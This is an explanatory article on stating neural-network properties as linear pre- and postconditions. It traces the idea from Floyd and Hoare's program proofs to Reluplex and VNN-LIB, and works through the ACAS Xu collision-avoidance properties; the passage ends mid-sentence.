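# Stating input and output properties of neural networks with linear constraints

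## Background: networks, linear constraints, and conditions on inputs and outputs

Neural network verification is a branch of computer science that aims to prove that a neural network behaves acceptably on every input in some set, including inputs nobody has tried. Such a proof needs a precise claim, which usually consists of a condition that selects the inputs and a condition that their outputs must meet. Both conditions most often consist of linear inequalities such as x1 + 2x2 ≤ 5, where each variable is multiplied by a constant and the results are added.

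Testing alone cannot settle such a claim. A network that takes real numbers has infinitely many possible inputs, and good results on a large sample may not carry over to new situations (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019, *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*). Correct behaviour is also usually impossible to define in full. Nobody can say in mathematical terms which grids of pixels show a cat, and Bollig (2026) notes in *Verification of Neural Networks* that such a definition would probably make the network unnecessary. People can, however, state some of the properties a network should have. Albarghouthi (2021) gives examples in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*: a slightly brighter photograph of a dog should still get the label "dog", and a robot with an obstacle on its right should not turn right.

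### ReLU networks

A feedforward neural network is a function that passes a fixed number of real inputs through a series of layers and returns a fixed number of real outputs. It has no loops and no memory of earlier inputs. Each unit in a layer computes a weighted sum of its inputs and adds a constant, the bias. The weights and bias are fixed, so this step is an affine map. The unit then applies an activation function to the result. In matrix notation, a layer with weight matrix A, bias vector b and activation function f maps x to f(Ax + b), and the network is the composition of its layers.

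The relevant activation function here is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Each layer of a ReLU network uses either ReLU or no activation function, and a layer without one is usually the last. Convolutional networks, which are common for images, also count as ReLU networks if their activations are ReLUs, because missing connections can be treated as connections with weight 0. The definition excludes networks with smooth activation functions, such as the S-shaped sigmoid.

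For a given input, each ReLU unit is either on, in which case it outputs its sum unchanged, or off, in which case its sum is negative and it outputs 0. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, count a sum of exactly zero as on. The activation pattern of an input records which units are on. On all inputs with the same pattern, the network computes a single affine map. A finite network has finitely many patterns, so its function consists of finitely many flat pieces. These pieces meet without gaps, so the function is continuous and piecewise linear.

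### The maximum network

Bollig's lecture notes contain a ReLU network small enough to work through by hand. It has two inputs, three ReLU units and one output:

y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2) − ReLU(−x2)

The rows of the first weight matrix are (1, −1), (0, 1) and (0, −1), the second matrix is the single row (1, 1, −1), and all biases are zero. The network computes the larger of its two inputs, x1 and x2. It uses two units to copy x2, because a single ReLU unit cannot output a negative number. Since ReLU(x2) − ReLU(−x2) = x2, the output is y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + x2. If x1 is larger, the ReLU term adds x1 − x2, so y = x1. Otherwise it adds zero, so y = x2.

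Here is the calculation at two points.

| Input (x1, x2) | Sums x1 − x2, x2, −x2 | After ReLU | Output y | Activation pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 1, 1, −1 | 1, 1, 0 | 2 | on, on, off |
| (1, 3) | −2, 3, −3 | 0, 3, 0 | 3 | off, on, off |

Not all of the eight patterns possible with three units occur. The units that receive x2 and −x2 are never both off, and they are both on only when x2 is 0. With x1 on the horizontal axis and x2 on the vertical axis, the diagonal x1 = x2 and the horizontal axis cut the plane into four wedges, each with its own pattern. The output is x1 below the diagonal and x2 above it, so the function's graph bends only along the diagonal. Crossing the horizontal axis changes the pattern but not the formula for y.

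### Shapes made of linear inequalities

The points that satisfy one linear inequality a·x ≤ b form a halfspace. In the plane, for example, the halfspace x1 + x2 ≤ 4 consists of the line x1 + x2 = 4 and all points on the same side of it as the origin.

A polytope is the intersection of finitely many halfspaces. Adding x1 ≥ 0 and x2 ≥ 0 to the inequality above gives a triangle with corners (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4). Polytopes are convex, meaning that the line segment between any two of their points stays inside. They can be unbounded, like the quarter-plane x1 ≥ 0, x2 ≥ 0. Usage varies, however, and *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* (2020) defines the verification problem only for bounded polytopes with nonzero width in every direction.

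Multiplying both sides by −1 turns a "≥" into a "≤", and an equation is equivalent to two opposite inequalities. Any finite list of these constraints can therefore be written as Ax ≤ b, with one row of the matrix A for each inequality. The paper on *DNNV* (2021), a software framework for network verification, proves this as a lemma before using it to translate properties into a common form.

A box is a polytope whose only constraints are a lower and an upper bound on each coordinate. In the plane, it is a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes. The box 0 ≤ x1 ≤ 2, 1 ≤ x2 ≤ 3 is a square, so we can also describe it by its centre (1, 2) and the distance 1 that it extends from the centre along each axis. The triangle above is not a box, because the constraint x1 + x2 ≤ 4 involves both coordinates.

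A linear program is the problem of finding a solution to a system of linear inequalities, either any solution or one that makes some linear quantity as large or as small as possible. On the triangle, for example, the quantity x1 + 2x2 reaches its maximum of 8 at the corner (0, 4). This corner is the last point of the triangle that the line x1 + 2x2 = 0 touches as it slides outwards without turning. Computers can solve linear programs in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the system, and much of this field depends on that.

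Some regions need more than one polytope. A semilinear set is a finite union of polytopes, whose inequalities may be strict (<) or non-strict (≤). An L-shaped floor plan is semilinear because two rectangles cover it. The region outside a box in the plane is also semilinear because it is the union of four halfspaces, each given by a strict inequality. A disc is not semilinear because a finite number of straight edges cannot form its curved boundary. The distinction matters for conditions on all inputs close to a given one. Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, notes that the region within a fixed distance of a point is semilinear if distance means the largest difference in any coordinate or the sum of the differences. In the plane, these regions are a square and a diamond, whereas straight-line distance gives a disc.

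Functions can also be semilinear. *How Expressive Are Graph Neural Networks in the Presence of Node Identifiers?* (2026) defines a function as semilinear if linear inequalities with rational coefficients divide its inputs into finitely many parts and the function is linear on each part. The maximum of x1 and x2 is semilinear, with the two parts x1 ≥ x2 and x1 < x2. Every ReLU network with rational weights also computes a semilinear function.

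### The general form of a property

Write N for the network, P for a condition on its inputs and Q for a condition on its outputs. The standard property is then:

for every x, if P(x) holds, then Q(N(x)) holds.

P is the precondition and Q is the postcondition, terms from program verification. Liu and colleagues write the same statement with sets, requiring that f(x) lies in Y whenever x lies in X. They take X to be a polytope and Y to be either a polytope or the complement of one.

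For the maximum network, one property in words is: if the first input is between 0 and 2 and the second is between 1 and 3, the output is at most 3. In inequalities:

if 0 ≤ x1 ≤ 2 and 1 ≤ x2 ≤ 3, then y ≤ 3.

It is true because the larger of two numbers cannot exceed 3 when neither number does. The precondition is the square from the previous section, and the postcondition is a halfspace on the number line. The property only constrains outputs for inputs inside the square, so it still holds even though the network outputs 5 at (5, 1).

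Both conditions fit the pattern Ax ≤ b. For the precondition, the rows of A are (−1, 0), (1, 0), (0, −1) and (0, 1), and b is (0, 2, −1, 3). For the postcondition, A is the single number 1 and b is 3. This is why Wurm calls the input and output specifications "Linear Programming instances". The name can mislead newcomers. Each condition alone is a linear program, but checking whether the property holds is not one in general, because the network that maps inputs to outputs contains ReLUs.

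A counterexample is an input that satisfies the precondition and whose output violates the postcondition. The maximum network has none for this property, but Bollig also lists a second network of exactly the same shape with less tidy weights:

y = 0.24·ReLU(0.33x1 + 0.2x2) + 0.84·ReLU(−0.1x1 + 1.13x2) + 0.97·ReLU(1.03x1 − 1.03x2) + 0.07

The network seems to roughly approximate the maximum function, sending (3, 2) to about 3.05 and (4, 9) to about 9.03. At (0, 3), an input in the square, the first two ReLUs give 0.6 and 3.39, the third gives 0, and the output is about 3.06. This exceeds the bound of 3, so the property is false for this network. Whether an excess of 0.06 does any harm depends on why somebody chose that bound.

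The most common property in published work is local robustness, which requires a classifier to give the same label to all inputs within a set distance of a given input. The classifier computes one score per label and picks the label with the highest score. If distance is measured as the largest difference in any coordinate, the precondition is a box around the given input. The postcondition is a list of inequalities, each requiring the desired label's score to exceed that of one other label.

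### Queries, verdicts, and what makes a solver sound or complete

A solver is a program that tries to determine whether a property holds. It normally receives the property as a query for a counterexample, an x such that P(x) holds and Q(N(x)) fails. The common text format for such queries is VNN-LIB, and *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) describes its current version. The query for the example consists of a declaration that names the network's input X and its output Y, followed by five assertions. The format counts positions from zero, so X[0] is x1.

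```
(assert (>= X[0] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 2.0))
(assert (>= X[1] 1.0))
(assert (<= X[1] 3.0))
(assert (> Y[0] 3.0))
```

The last line negates the postcondition. The five assertions together describe a failure rather than a list of requirements, so the property holds if no input meets all of them. The annual competition for these solvers uses the same convention, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

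A postcondition with a single inequality is easy to negate. A postcondition with several inequalities fails when any one of them fails, so its negation is a disjunction, and the outputs that violate it form a semilinear set instead of a single polytope. A local robustness query, for example, is a search for an input in the box at which at least one other label scores at least as high as the desired one.

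Theoretical papers often study the search directly. Sälzer and Lange ask whether some valid input leads to a valid output, which they call the reachability problem. Here, "valid" means only that the numbers satisfy the stated inequalities. In a safety question, the output inequalities may well describe the outputs to avoid.

A solver can return three verdicts: the property holds, the property is violated, or unknown. It is sound if it never reports that a violated property holds, and complete if it always reaches a correct verdict, given enough time. Liu and colleagues survey methods that are all sound, but several give up completeness for speed by working with a region that contains all possible outputs and perhaps more.

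The maximum network illustrates this. On the square, x1 − x2 lies between −3 and 1, so the first ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 1. ReLU(x2) lies between 1 and 3, and ReLU(−x2) is 0. Adding these bounds gives 1 ≤ y ≤ 4. The upper bound is correct but loose, because y = 4 would require both x2 = 3 and x1 − x2 = 1, and then x1 would be 4, which is outside the square. A solver that stopped here could prove y ≤ 4 but would have to return "unknown" for y ≤ 3, although that property is true.

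Unsoundness is the worse fault, and the competition's scoring reflects this. A correct verdict earns 10 points, "unknown" earns none, and a wrong verdict loses 150. The organisers usually do not know the correct verdict in advance, so when two solvers disagree, Ladner and colleagues put the burden of proof on the one that reports a violation, since it can provide a counterexample that anyone can check by running the network once.

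## How pre- and postconditions came from program verification to neural networks

Preconditions and postconditions began as a way to prove that ordinary programs work. In 1949, Alan Turing proved a short factorial program correct by proving a lemma for each instruction and combining the lemmas. Albarghouthi notes that people still prove programs correct in much the same way. Leroy (2021), in *How can we reason about software?*, counts Turing's paper among three that started the subject. Robert Floyd and C. A. R. Hoare wrote the other two.

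### Assertions about programs

Floyd (1967), in *Assigning Meanings to Programs*, drew programs as flowcharts and attached to each arrow a proposition that must be true whenever execution passes along it. To verify a flowchart, one proves for each command that if the proposition on the arrow leading in is true, the proposition on the arrow leading out will be true too. By induction, it follows for the whole program that if the initial values satisfy one relation, the final values satisfy another. One of Floyd's examples adds up n numbers. If n is a positive integer at the start and the program ends, the variable S equals their sum at the end.

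Floyd also saw that a machine could do much of this work. The programmer would only need to supply propositions at the entrances and on one arrow in each innermost loop, and a verifying program would fill in the others and try to prove them. Tools now work roughly this way. Filliâtre, in *Program proofs from Floyd's Assigning Meanings to Programs (1967)*, redoes Floyd's proofs with one of them, Why3. In Why3, "requires" introduces a precondition and "ensures" a postcondition, and the programmer still writes the proposition for the loop by hand.

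In 1969, Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, moved the method from flowcharts to program text. He wrote P {Q} R for "if P is true before program Q starts, R will be true when it finishes". Writers today usually put the braces around the conditions instead, as in {P} Q {R}, and call the whole thing a Hoare triple. His example divides x by y through repeated subtraction, with all variables ranging over the non-negative integers:

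```
r := x; q := 0;
while y ≤ r do
    r := r − y; q := 1 + q
```

When the program divides x = 7 by y = 2, r goes from 7 to 5, 3 and 1 while q counts up to 3. The precondition is "true", so it excludes no inputs. The postcondition is that r < y and x = r + y·q, meaning that q is the quotient and r is the remainder.

The proof uses the equation x = r + y·q, which is true before the loop because r = x and q = 0. Suppose it is true at the start of a pass, and y ≤ r. Then x = (r − y) + y·(1 + q), which is the same equation for the new values of r and q, so the pass preserves it. The loop stops only when y ≤ r is false, so both halves of the postcondition are then true. A proposition that every pass of a loop preserves is called an invariant, and finding one is often the hard part of such a proof. Hoare's version takes twelve lines, each justified by an axiom or rule, and he admitted that formal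 proofs of this kind are "excessively tedious".

His rules do not prove that a program ends. If y is 0, the loop keeps subtracting 0 and runs forever, but the triple still holds because it applies only to runs that finish.

### Linear relations and the solvers for them

Hoare's invariant multiplies two variables, so it is not linear, but it becomes linear if the divisor is fixed. With y = 2, for example, it is x = r + 2q. Cousot and Halbwachs (1978), in *Automatic discovery of linear restraints among variables of a program*, set out to find such relations automatically. *Applications of Polyhedral Computations*, a later survey, traces the use of convex polyhedra in program analysis to their paper. As the survey explains, the analysis interprets the program on convex polyhedra (called polytopes in the background section, and possibly unbounded) instead of a single number for each variable.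 Each polyhedron contains all the values that the variables can have at some point in the program, and possibly others.

For division by 2, a suitable polyhedron at the head of the loop is x = r + 2q, r ≥ 0, q ≥ 0, which is unbounded because x can be any non-negative number. When the loop ends, r < 2 also holds. An analysis that keeps a separate interval for each variable can find r ≥ 0 and q ≥ 0 but loses the equation, which is the useful part. However, intervals require much less computation, and the same trade-off arises in neural network verification. Linear relations suit variables that change by constant steps. In *Delay analysis in synchronous programs*, Halbwachs later applied the method to variables that count delays and found the results especially precise because such counters behave regularly.

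Solvers for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) took over another part of the work, the checking of individual proof steps. Take the step that preserves the invariant, again with y = 2. To prove it, one asks an SMT solver for numbers that would break it:

x = r + 2q, r ≥ 2, and x ≠ (r − 2) + 2(1 + q).

No such numbers exist, so the step is valid. The sign ≠ means "less than or greater than", so even this small query has two cases, each a linear program. *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) describes an SMT solver as combining a part that searches through true-or-false choices with a part that decides questions in a particular theory, such as linear arithmetic over the real numbers.

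Many of these solvers accept the same input language, SMT-LIB, which writes formulas in nested parentheses with the operator first. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) calls it a standard input for SMT solvers. A language and tools for linear inequalities therefore already existed when people first wanted to prove things about neural networks.

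### From programs to networks, 2010 to 2018

In 2010, Pulina and Tacchella brought the approach to neural networks in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, presented at a conference on computer-aided verification. They define a network as safe if its single output lies between two thresholds for every input in a box. This definition covers outputs that must never leave a given range, such as the dose of a drug or the reach of a robot arm. *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (2018) treats the 2010 paper as the start of the field.

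Pulina and Tacchella's networks used the S-shaped logistic function, which linear arithmetic cannot express. They therefore covered its curve with a row of small rectangles and gave a solver the resulting linear constraints. If this coarser network cannot leave the permitted range, the real one cannot either. If the solver finds a violation, their tool runs the real network on that input. If the real output is within the range, the tool makes the rectangles narrower and tries again. They adapted this cycle from a technique for verifying hardware and software.

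They tested it on a network that predicts one coordinate of a robot arm's hand from the angles of its six joints. They trained the network on 141 simulated examples, and the coordinate was within 0.35 metres of zero in all of them. In cross-validation, which held out each example in turn for testing, the typical error was 0.024 metres and the largest was 0.123 metres.

| Permitted range (metres) | Verdict | Rounds | Total time (seconds) |
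|---|---|---|---|
| −0.350 to 0.350 | unsafe | 8 | 1.95 |
| −0.450 to 0.450 | unsafe | 9 | 3.15 |
| −0.550 to 0.550 | unsafe | 12 | 6.87 |
| −0.575 to 0.575 | safe | 11 | 6.16 |
| −0.600 to 0.600 | safe | 1 | 0.79 |
| −0.650 to 0.650 | safe | 1 | 0.80 |

So some input makes the network predict a position more than 0.55 metres from zero. This was hard to predict from the cross-validation, since 0.35 plus the largest error is only about 0.47. Some of the excess may not be the network's error, because a box of joint angles can include combinations that would also take the real arm out of range. The checks near the true limit took the most work because the rectangles there have to follow the curve closely before the solver can decide.

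These networks had only 6 nodes, according to Ehlers, who reports that Scheibler and colleagues still found 26 nodes challenging in 2015, when they verified a network that controls a pendulum. In *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2016), Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues also used SMT solving, to check whether small manipulations of an image could change the label a classifier gives it. According to Ehlers, their method partly relies on checking a discrete set of points and does not support general properties.

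ReLU networks suited the older tools better because, once a solver has chosen which units are on, the network is an affine map. Linear arithmetic describes that map exactly, so there is no need to cover curves with rectangles. General SMT solvers could accept these problems but had to try too many combinations of on and off units. In 2017, Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, which extends a standard algorithm for linear programs to handle ReLUs directly. Ehlers reports that it scaled orders of magnitude better than the general solvers MathSAT and Yices. He published his own solver the same year, which also supports units that output the maximum of several inputs, common in image networks.

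Ehlers defines the verification problem as a search for input values that, together with the outputs the network computes from them, satisfy a list of linear constraints. A single constraint may involve both inputs and outputs, which makes this form slightly more general than a separate precondition and postcondition. For example, one could search for a case where the maximum network in the background section gives y < x1. No such case exists, since the maximum of x1 and another number is never less than x1.

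In 2018, Gehr and colleagues presented AI2, which applies abstract interpretation, the theory behind Cousot and Halbwachs's method, to networks with ReLUs. It pushes a region of inputs through the network layer by layer, like the interval calculation that gave 1 ≤ y ≤ 4 for the maximum network. Pulina and Tacchella had already described their own method for networks as abstract interpretation with intervals. AI2 gave up precision to handle larger networks.

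By then several groups had solvers but no shared language for writing queries. VNN-LIB filled that gap, and Pulina and Tacchella were again involved. They co-wrote *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNNLIB and CoCoNet* (Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues, 2023), which presents VNN-LIB as a common standard for describing networks and their properties. Cordeiro and colleagues identify the language as a subset of SMT-LIB, restricted to linear arithmetic over real numbers. This explains the parentheses in a VNN-LIB query and why its last lines describe a failure. The network itself is stored in a separate file, in the ONNX format.

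Albarghouthi's textbook made the link to Hoare visible in its notation. It writes properties as

{ precondition } r ← f(x) { postcondition }

where the middle part runs the network f and stores its output in r. The example from the background section becomes

{ 0 ≤ x1 ≤ 2, 1 ≤ x2 ≤ 3 } y ← N(x1, x2) { y ≤ 3 }.

The middle part can contain several calls, even to different networks, so the notation can express that two networks agree. Albarghouthi leaves out Hoare's proof rules but notes that many appear implicitly in the algorithms.

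### The same form from optimisation

Researchers in optimisation had their own reason to write properties this way: a linear quantity is something they can bound. Dvijotham, Gowal and colleagues (2018), in *Training Verified Learners with Learned Verifiers*, require that

c·N(x) + d ≤ 0 for every x in a given set,

where the vector c and the number d define the property. The outputs must therefore lie in a halfspace. The left-hand side is a single number, so a search for a counterexample amounts to making that number as large as possible. The property holds exactly when the maximum is at most 0. For the maximum network and the postcondition y ≤ 3, c is 1 and d is −3, and the maximum over the square is exactly 0. If a postcondition has several inequalities, each gets its own maximisation. Robustness for a classifier with ten labels takes nine.

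Finding the exact maximum is hard in general, but any upper bound of 0 or less is enough for a proof. To get such a bound, Dvijotham and colleagues replace the equations that connect each layer to the next with extra terms in the objective. Each term is the amount by which an equation fails, multiplied by a constant. In a real run of the network every equation holds, so these terms are zero. The maximum of the new problem is therefore at least the true maximum, whatever the constants are.

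A simplified version works by hand on the maximum network, whose output is y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + x2. Let s stand for the sum that enters the first unit, and allow it to be any number between −3 and 1, whether or not it equals x1 − x2. With a constant λ, the quantity to maximise is

ReLU(s) + x2 − 3 + λ(x1 − x2 − s).

If λ = 0, the maximum is 1, which gives the old bound y ≤ 4. If λ = 1/4, the terms with s contribute at most 3/4 and the rest at most −1/4, so the maximum is 1/2 and y ≤ 3.5. This is the tightest bound any λ gives, but it is still too weak to prove the true property y ≤ 3.

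Dvijotham and colleagues wanted to do more than check finished networks, because a verifier that finds a fault does not show how to repair it. They trained two networks together, one to do the task and one to propose the constants. The proposed constants will be imprecise, but this does not affect soundness, because a poor constant only makes the bound looser.

The paper cites work from formal verification and uses words such as "specification", so the two groups of researchers knew of each other by 2018. Still, its argument for the halfspace does not depend on Hoare's rules. The form is convenient for two separate reasons, which probably helped it become standard.

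### What carries over from programs

Floyd's definition of a counterexample applies to neural networks almost unchanged. He defined it as a choice of values that makes the proposition on entry to a command true and the one on exit false. For a network, the whole computation takes the place of the command, so a single input that satisfies the precondition but whose output violates the postcondition is enough to refute the property.

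A proof likewise covers every input that satisfies the precondition. Hoare complained that a programmer who has tried "a reasonably wide variety" of cases comes to believe the program will always work. People who judge a network by its accuracy on test examples can make the same mistake, as the robot arm shows.

The most practical idea carried over from program verification is Hoare's observation that a proof of a subroutine's assertions can serve as a lemma for any program that calls it. Suppose a program reads two sensors, clamps the readings to the ranges 0 to 2 and 1 to 3, and passes them to the maximum network. Clamping guarantees the network's precondition, and the network's property then guarantees y ≤ 3. By Hoare's rule for sequences of commands, the output is therefore at most 3 for any sensor readings. Whoever writes the rest of the program can rely on this bound without examining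 the network's weights.

Hoare added that one may always replace a subroutine with another that satisfies the same assertions. The second network from the background section does not satisfy them, because it outputs about 3.06 at (0, 3). A team that swaps or retrains a network has to prove the property again for the new network.

Proofs about programs and proofs about networks also share a weakness, because both rely on assumptions about the computer's arithmetic. Hoare's proofs hold only on a machine whose arithmetic obeys his axioms, and he distinguished three ways a computer might handle a sum that is too large. If the largest integer is 3, for example, 3 + 1 might not exist, might stay at 3 or might wrap round to 0. Cordeiro and colleagues note that verification often treats a network's numbers as exact reals, while training uses rounded floating-point numbers, and that researchers have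 found discrepancies between the two.

### What does not carry over

A feedforward network has no loops, so it always finishes and needs no invariants. A recurrent network, which processes a sequence such as a sentence, runs its loop only once for each element of the input. Albarghouthi points out that one can therefore write out the repetitions in advance as a longer network without a loop. In Floyd's scheme, a person had to supply propositions for the entrances and the loops. For a feedforward network, a person has to supply only the precondition, and a machine can in principle calculate the rest. Networks are easier to verify than programs in this respect, although the number of activation patterns can make the calculation very long.

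The layers of a trained network also have no stated purpose. A programmer who writes a subroutine to sort a list knows what should be true when it finishes, and can state it in the proof. Hoare expected the proof of a large program to reflect the program's structure, and thought it might even help explain why the program works. We can say what the units of the maximum network are for because its design is simple. The first unit, for example, computes how far x1 exceeds x2. This is hard to do for the second network, which has weights such as 0.33 and 1.13. Solvers do compute intermediate facts about layers, such as upper and lower bounds, but they derive these by arithmetic rather than from a designer's intent.

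The main difference is that nobody wrote down what the network should compute. A program that finishes and leaves x and y unchanged can satisfy Hoare's postcondition for division only by producing the correct quotient and remainder. By contrast, a network that outputs 0 for every input satisfies our example property y ≤ 3 but is useless for finding a maximum. More properties would exclude this network, but no list of properties would be complete for a task like recognising pedestrians.

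Ehlers therefore compares verified properties to safety cases, the arguments engineers assemble to show that a system is safe enough to use. Each property describes the desired output under some conditions and is not meant to cover all correct behaviour. The conditions are also hard to choose. Cordeiro and colleagues observe that a property should ideally concern only inputs the network will receive in operation, but these usually have no mathematical definition. The common substitute is a small region around each training example.

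### The need for programming-language support

Cordeiro and colleagues argue that researchers have put most of their effort into faster solvers and neglected the languages for writing properties. They criticize VNN-LIB as it was before version 2.0. A query could refer to only one network, and the user had to negate the property by hand. Users could not define a condition once and reuse it, so a robustness property that takes one line of mathematics took a couple of thousand lines for a small image classifier. Queries also could not refer to a dataset, though properties about regions around training examples may involve millions of examples.

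They also found the meaning of the formats too vague. Neither the syntax nor the semantics of VNN-LIB had a formal definition, and the ONNX documentation described convolution, a basic operation in image networks, in a single informal sentence. Users could not be certain that a query meant what they intended, and nobody could prove that a tool interpreted it correctly. A team may also train a network towards one version of a property and verify a slightly different one, and the paper reports that this has happened even with simple robustness. They would like a single language that compiles to a form suitable for both training and verification.

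Two prototypes, CAISAR and Vehicle, already translate properties written at a higher level into queries. CAISAR derives its language from WhyML, the language of the Why3 tool that Filliâtre used for Floyd's programs. It can handle several networks at once and send the same property to many solvers. Vehicle works with fewer solvers, but it checks before verification that the sizes of inputs and outputs match. It can also export a proved property of a network to the proof assistant Agda, where the property can serve as a lemma in a proof about the larger system.

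## Translating a safety requirement into linear constraints

A safety requirement usually starts as a sentence about aircraft, roads or images, and someone then has to translate it into inequalities on a network's inputs and outputs. The standard worked example comes from aviation. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues tested their solver on 45 collision-avoidance networks, which have since become a benchmark for many other solvers.

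### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It uses measurements of its own aircraft and a nearby one, called the intruder, to advise its own aircraft whether to turn. Developers first stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 GB, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. The neural networks that replace the table need less than 3 MB. Earlier certification methods included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues consider these methods insufficient for the networks.

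The table has seven inputs. The developers restricted two of them to a few fixed values and trained a separate network for each combination. These two are the previous advisory, with five values, and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, with nine values from 0 to 100 seconds. That makes 45 networks, each with the five remaining inputs:

| Position | Input | Allowed values | Mean | Range |
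|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Distance to the intruder | 0 to 60,760 ft | 19,791.091 | 60,261 |
| 1 | Direction of the intruder, seen from own heading | −π to π radians | 0 | 2π |
| 2 | Heading of the intruder, relative to own heading | −π to π radians | 0 | 2π |
| 3 | Own speed | 100 to 1,200 ft/s | 650 | 1,100 |
| 4 | Speed of the intruder | 0 to 1,200 ft/s | 600 | 1,200 |

The last two columns matter for scaling, explained below. Angles run counterclockwise, so a positive direction means that the intruder is on the left.

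Each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU units, 300 in total. Its outputs are scores for five advisories: clear of conflict (no turn needed), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn by 3. The advisory with the lowest score is best, whereas most classifiers pick the highest score.

### From feet to scaled numbers

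Property 1 of the paper concerns an intruder that is far away and much slower than the own aircraft. In that situation, the score for "clear of conflict" should stay below a fixed threshold. In physical units:

if distance ≥ 55,947.691 ft, own speed ≥ 1,145 ft/s and intruder speed ≤ 60 ft/s, then the score for clear of conflict ≤ 1500.

The networks do not work in feet, however. Before training, the developers subtracted a mean from each input and divided the result by a range, so that distances in the tens of thousands and angles around 1 ended up at a similar size. The network files store these constants. For the distance, the conversion gives

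(55,947.691 − 19,791.091) / 60,261 = 36,156.6 / 60,261 = 0.6.

The result is exactly 0.6, so somebody probably chose a round number on the scaled axis and converted it back to feet. The two speed limits also become round numbers, 0.45 and −0.45.

All five output scores have the same mean, about 7.51888, and the same range, 373.94992. The bound of 1500 therefore becomes (1500 − 7.51888) / 373.94992, or about 3.99113.

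The requirement contains only three bounds on the inputs, but a box in five dimensions needs ten. The other seven come from the allowed values in the table above.

| Input | Physical bounds | Scaled bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 55,947.691 to 60,760 ft | 0.6 to 0.67986 |
| Direction of the intruder | −π to π | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| Heading of the intruder | −π to π | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| Own speed | 1,145 to 1,200 ft/s | 0.45 to 0.5 |
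| Speed of the intruder | 0 to 60 ft/s | −0.5 to −0.45 |

CAISAR's *Functional properties of ACAS-Xu*, a tutorial for the verification tool from the previous section, includes an input file for this property with the same ten bounds and the same output bound, 3.99113. The file's lower bound on distance begins 0.59999999999999997, which is the 64-bit number closest to 0.6.

The extra bounds narrow the claim slightly. The requirement covers every distant intruder, but the box stops at 60,760 ft, so a proof about the box doesn't cover intruders beyond that distance. If the program around the network clamps larger distances to 60,760 ft, as in the sensor example in the previous section, the proof covers those cases too.

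Scaling never makes a linear constraint nonlinear. If each physical input is xi = ri·zi + mi, where zi is the scaled input, ri the range and mi the mean, then the inequality a1x1 + … + anxn ≤ b becomes

a1r1z1 + … + anrnzn ≤ b − (a1m1 + … + anmn).

The coefficients change, but the constraint is still a halfspace, so a tool can do the conversion automatically. Another file from CAISAR keeps the bound at 1500 and applies functions that convert the network's inputs and outputs back to physical units, which makes the file easier to compare with the original requirement.

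Sources can differ in sign convention as well as units. MathWorks, the maker of MATLAB, states property 1 with the opposite sign, requiring a score of at least −1500. This fits a version of the networks in which the highest score is best. Anyone who takes a bound from one source and a network from another needs to check that both use the same convention.

### The VNN-LIB 1.0 file

Written in the widely used version 1.0 of VNN-LIB, property 1 looks like this:

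```
; Property 1: distant and much slower intruder
(declare-const X_0 Real)
(declare-const X_1 Real)
(declare-const X_2 Real)
(declare-const X_3 Real)
(declare-const X_4 Real)
(declare-const Y_0 Real)
(declare-const Y_1 Real)
(declare-const Y_2 Real)
(declare-const Y_3 Real)
(declare-const Y_4 Real)

; distance
(assert (>= X_0 0.6))
(assert (<= X_0 0.679857769))
; direction of the intruder
(assert (>= X_1 -0.5))
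(assert (<= X_1 0.5))
; heading of the intruder
(assert (>= X_2 -0.5))
(assert (<= X_2 0.5))
; own speed
(assert (>= X_3 0.45))
(assert (<= X_3 0.5))
; speed of the intruder
(assert (>= X_4 -0.5))
(assert (<= X_4 -0.45))

; violation: clear of conflict scores above 1500
(assert (> Y_0 3.991125646))
```

Lines that begin with a semicolon are comments. The ten declarations introduce one variable for each input and output, numbered from zero in the network's order. Roy and colleagues explain that, by convention, names beginning with X stand for inputs and those beginning with Y for outputs. Y_0 is the score for "clear of conflict". The file must declare the other four scores even though this property does not use them.

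The next ten assertions define the box from the table, two per input. The last line is the negated postcondition because the file describes a counterexample, as in the VNN-LIB 2.0 example in the background section.

The last line uses a strict inequality because the negation of "at most" is "greater than". With >=, a score of exactly 1500 would count as a violation. Proving that query unsatisfiable would still establish the property, but a reported counterexample might be an input with a score of 1500, which the property allows.

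Since each network has its own file, one property file can be used for all 45 networks. Katz and colleagues tested property 1 on each one. It held for 41, and the solver ran out of time on the other four.

Roy and colleagues report that solvers have implemented incompatible variants of version 1.0. Even the rule for naming variables varies. Demarchi and colleagues, who propose the format, require variable names to match the identifiers in the network file rather than always be X and Y.

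### Properties about the lowest or highest score

A pilot or autopilot acts on the best advisory, not on the value of its score, so most of the ACAS Xu properties compare scores. Property 2 uses the same box as property 1 but requires that "clear of conflict" never has the highest score, which would make it the worst advice. A counterexample is an input where this score is at least as high as each of the others. In the file, four lines replace the last one:

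```
(assert (>= Y_0 Y_1))
(assert (>= Y_0 Y_2))
(assert (>= Y_0 Y_3))
(assert (>= Y_0 Y_4))
```

No conversion is necessary here. All five scores have the same mean and range, so scaling does not change their order.

The solver found violations of property 2 in 35 of the 36 networks it tested. Katz and colleagues later judged this behaviour acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, and these 36 all handle cases where the previous advisory was a turn. The inequalities correctly expressed the written requirement, but that requirement was stricter than necessary.

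All ten properties follow the same pattern:

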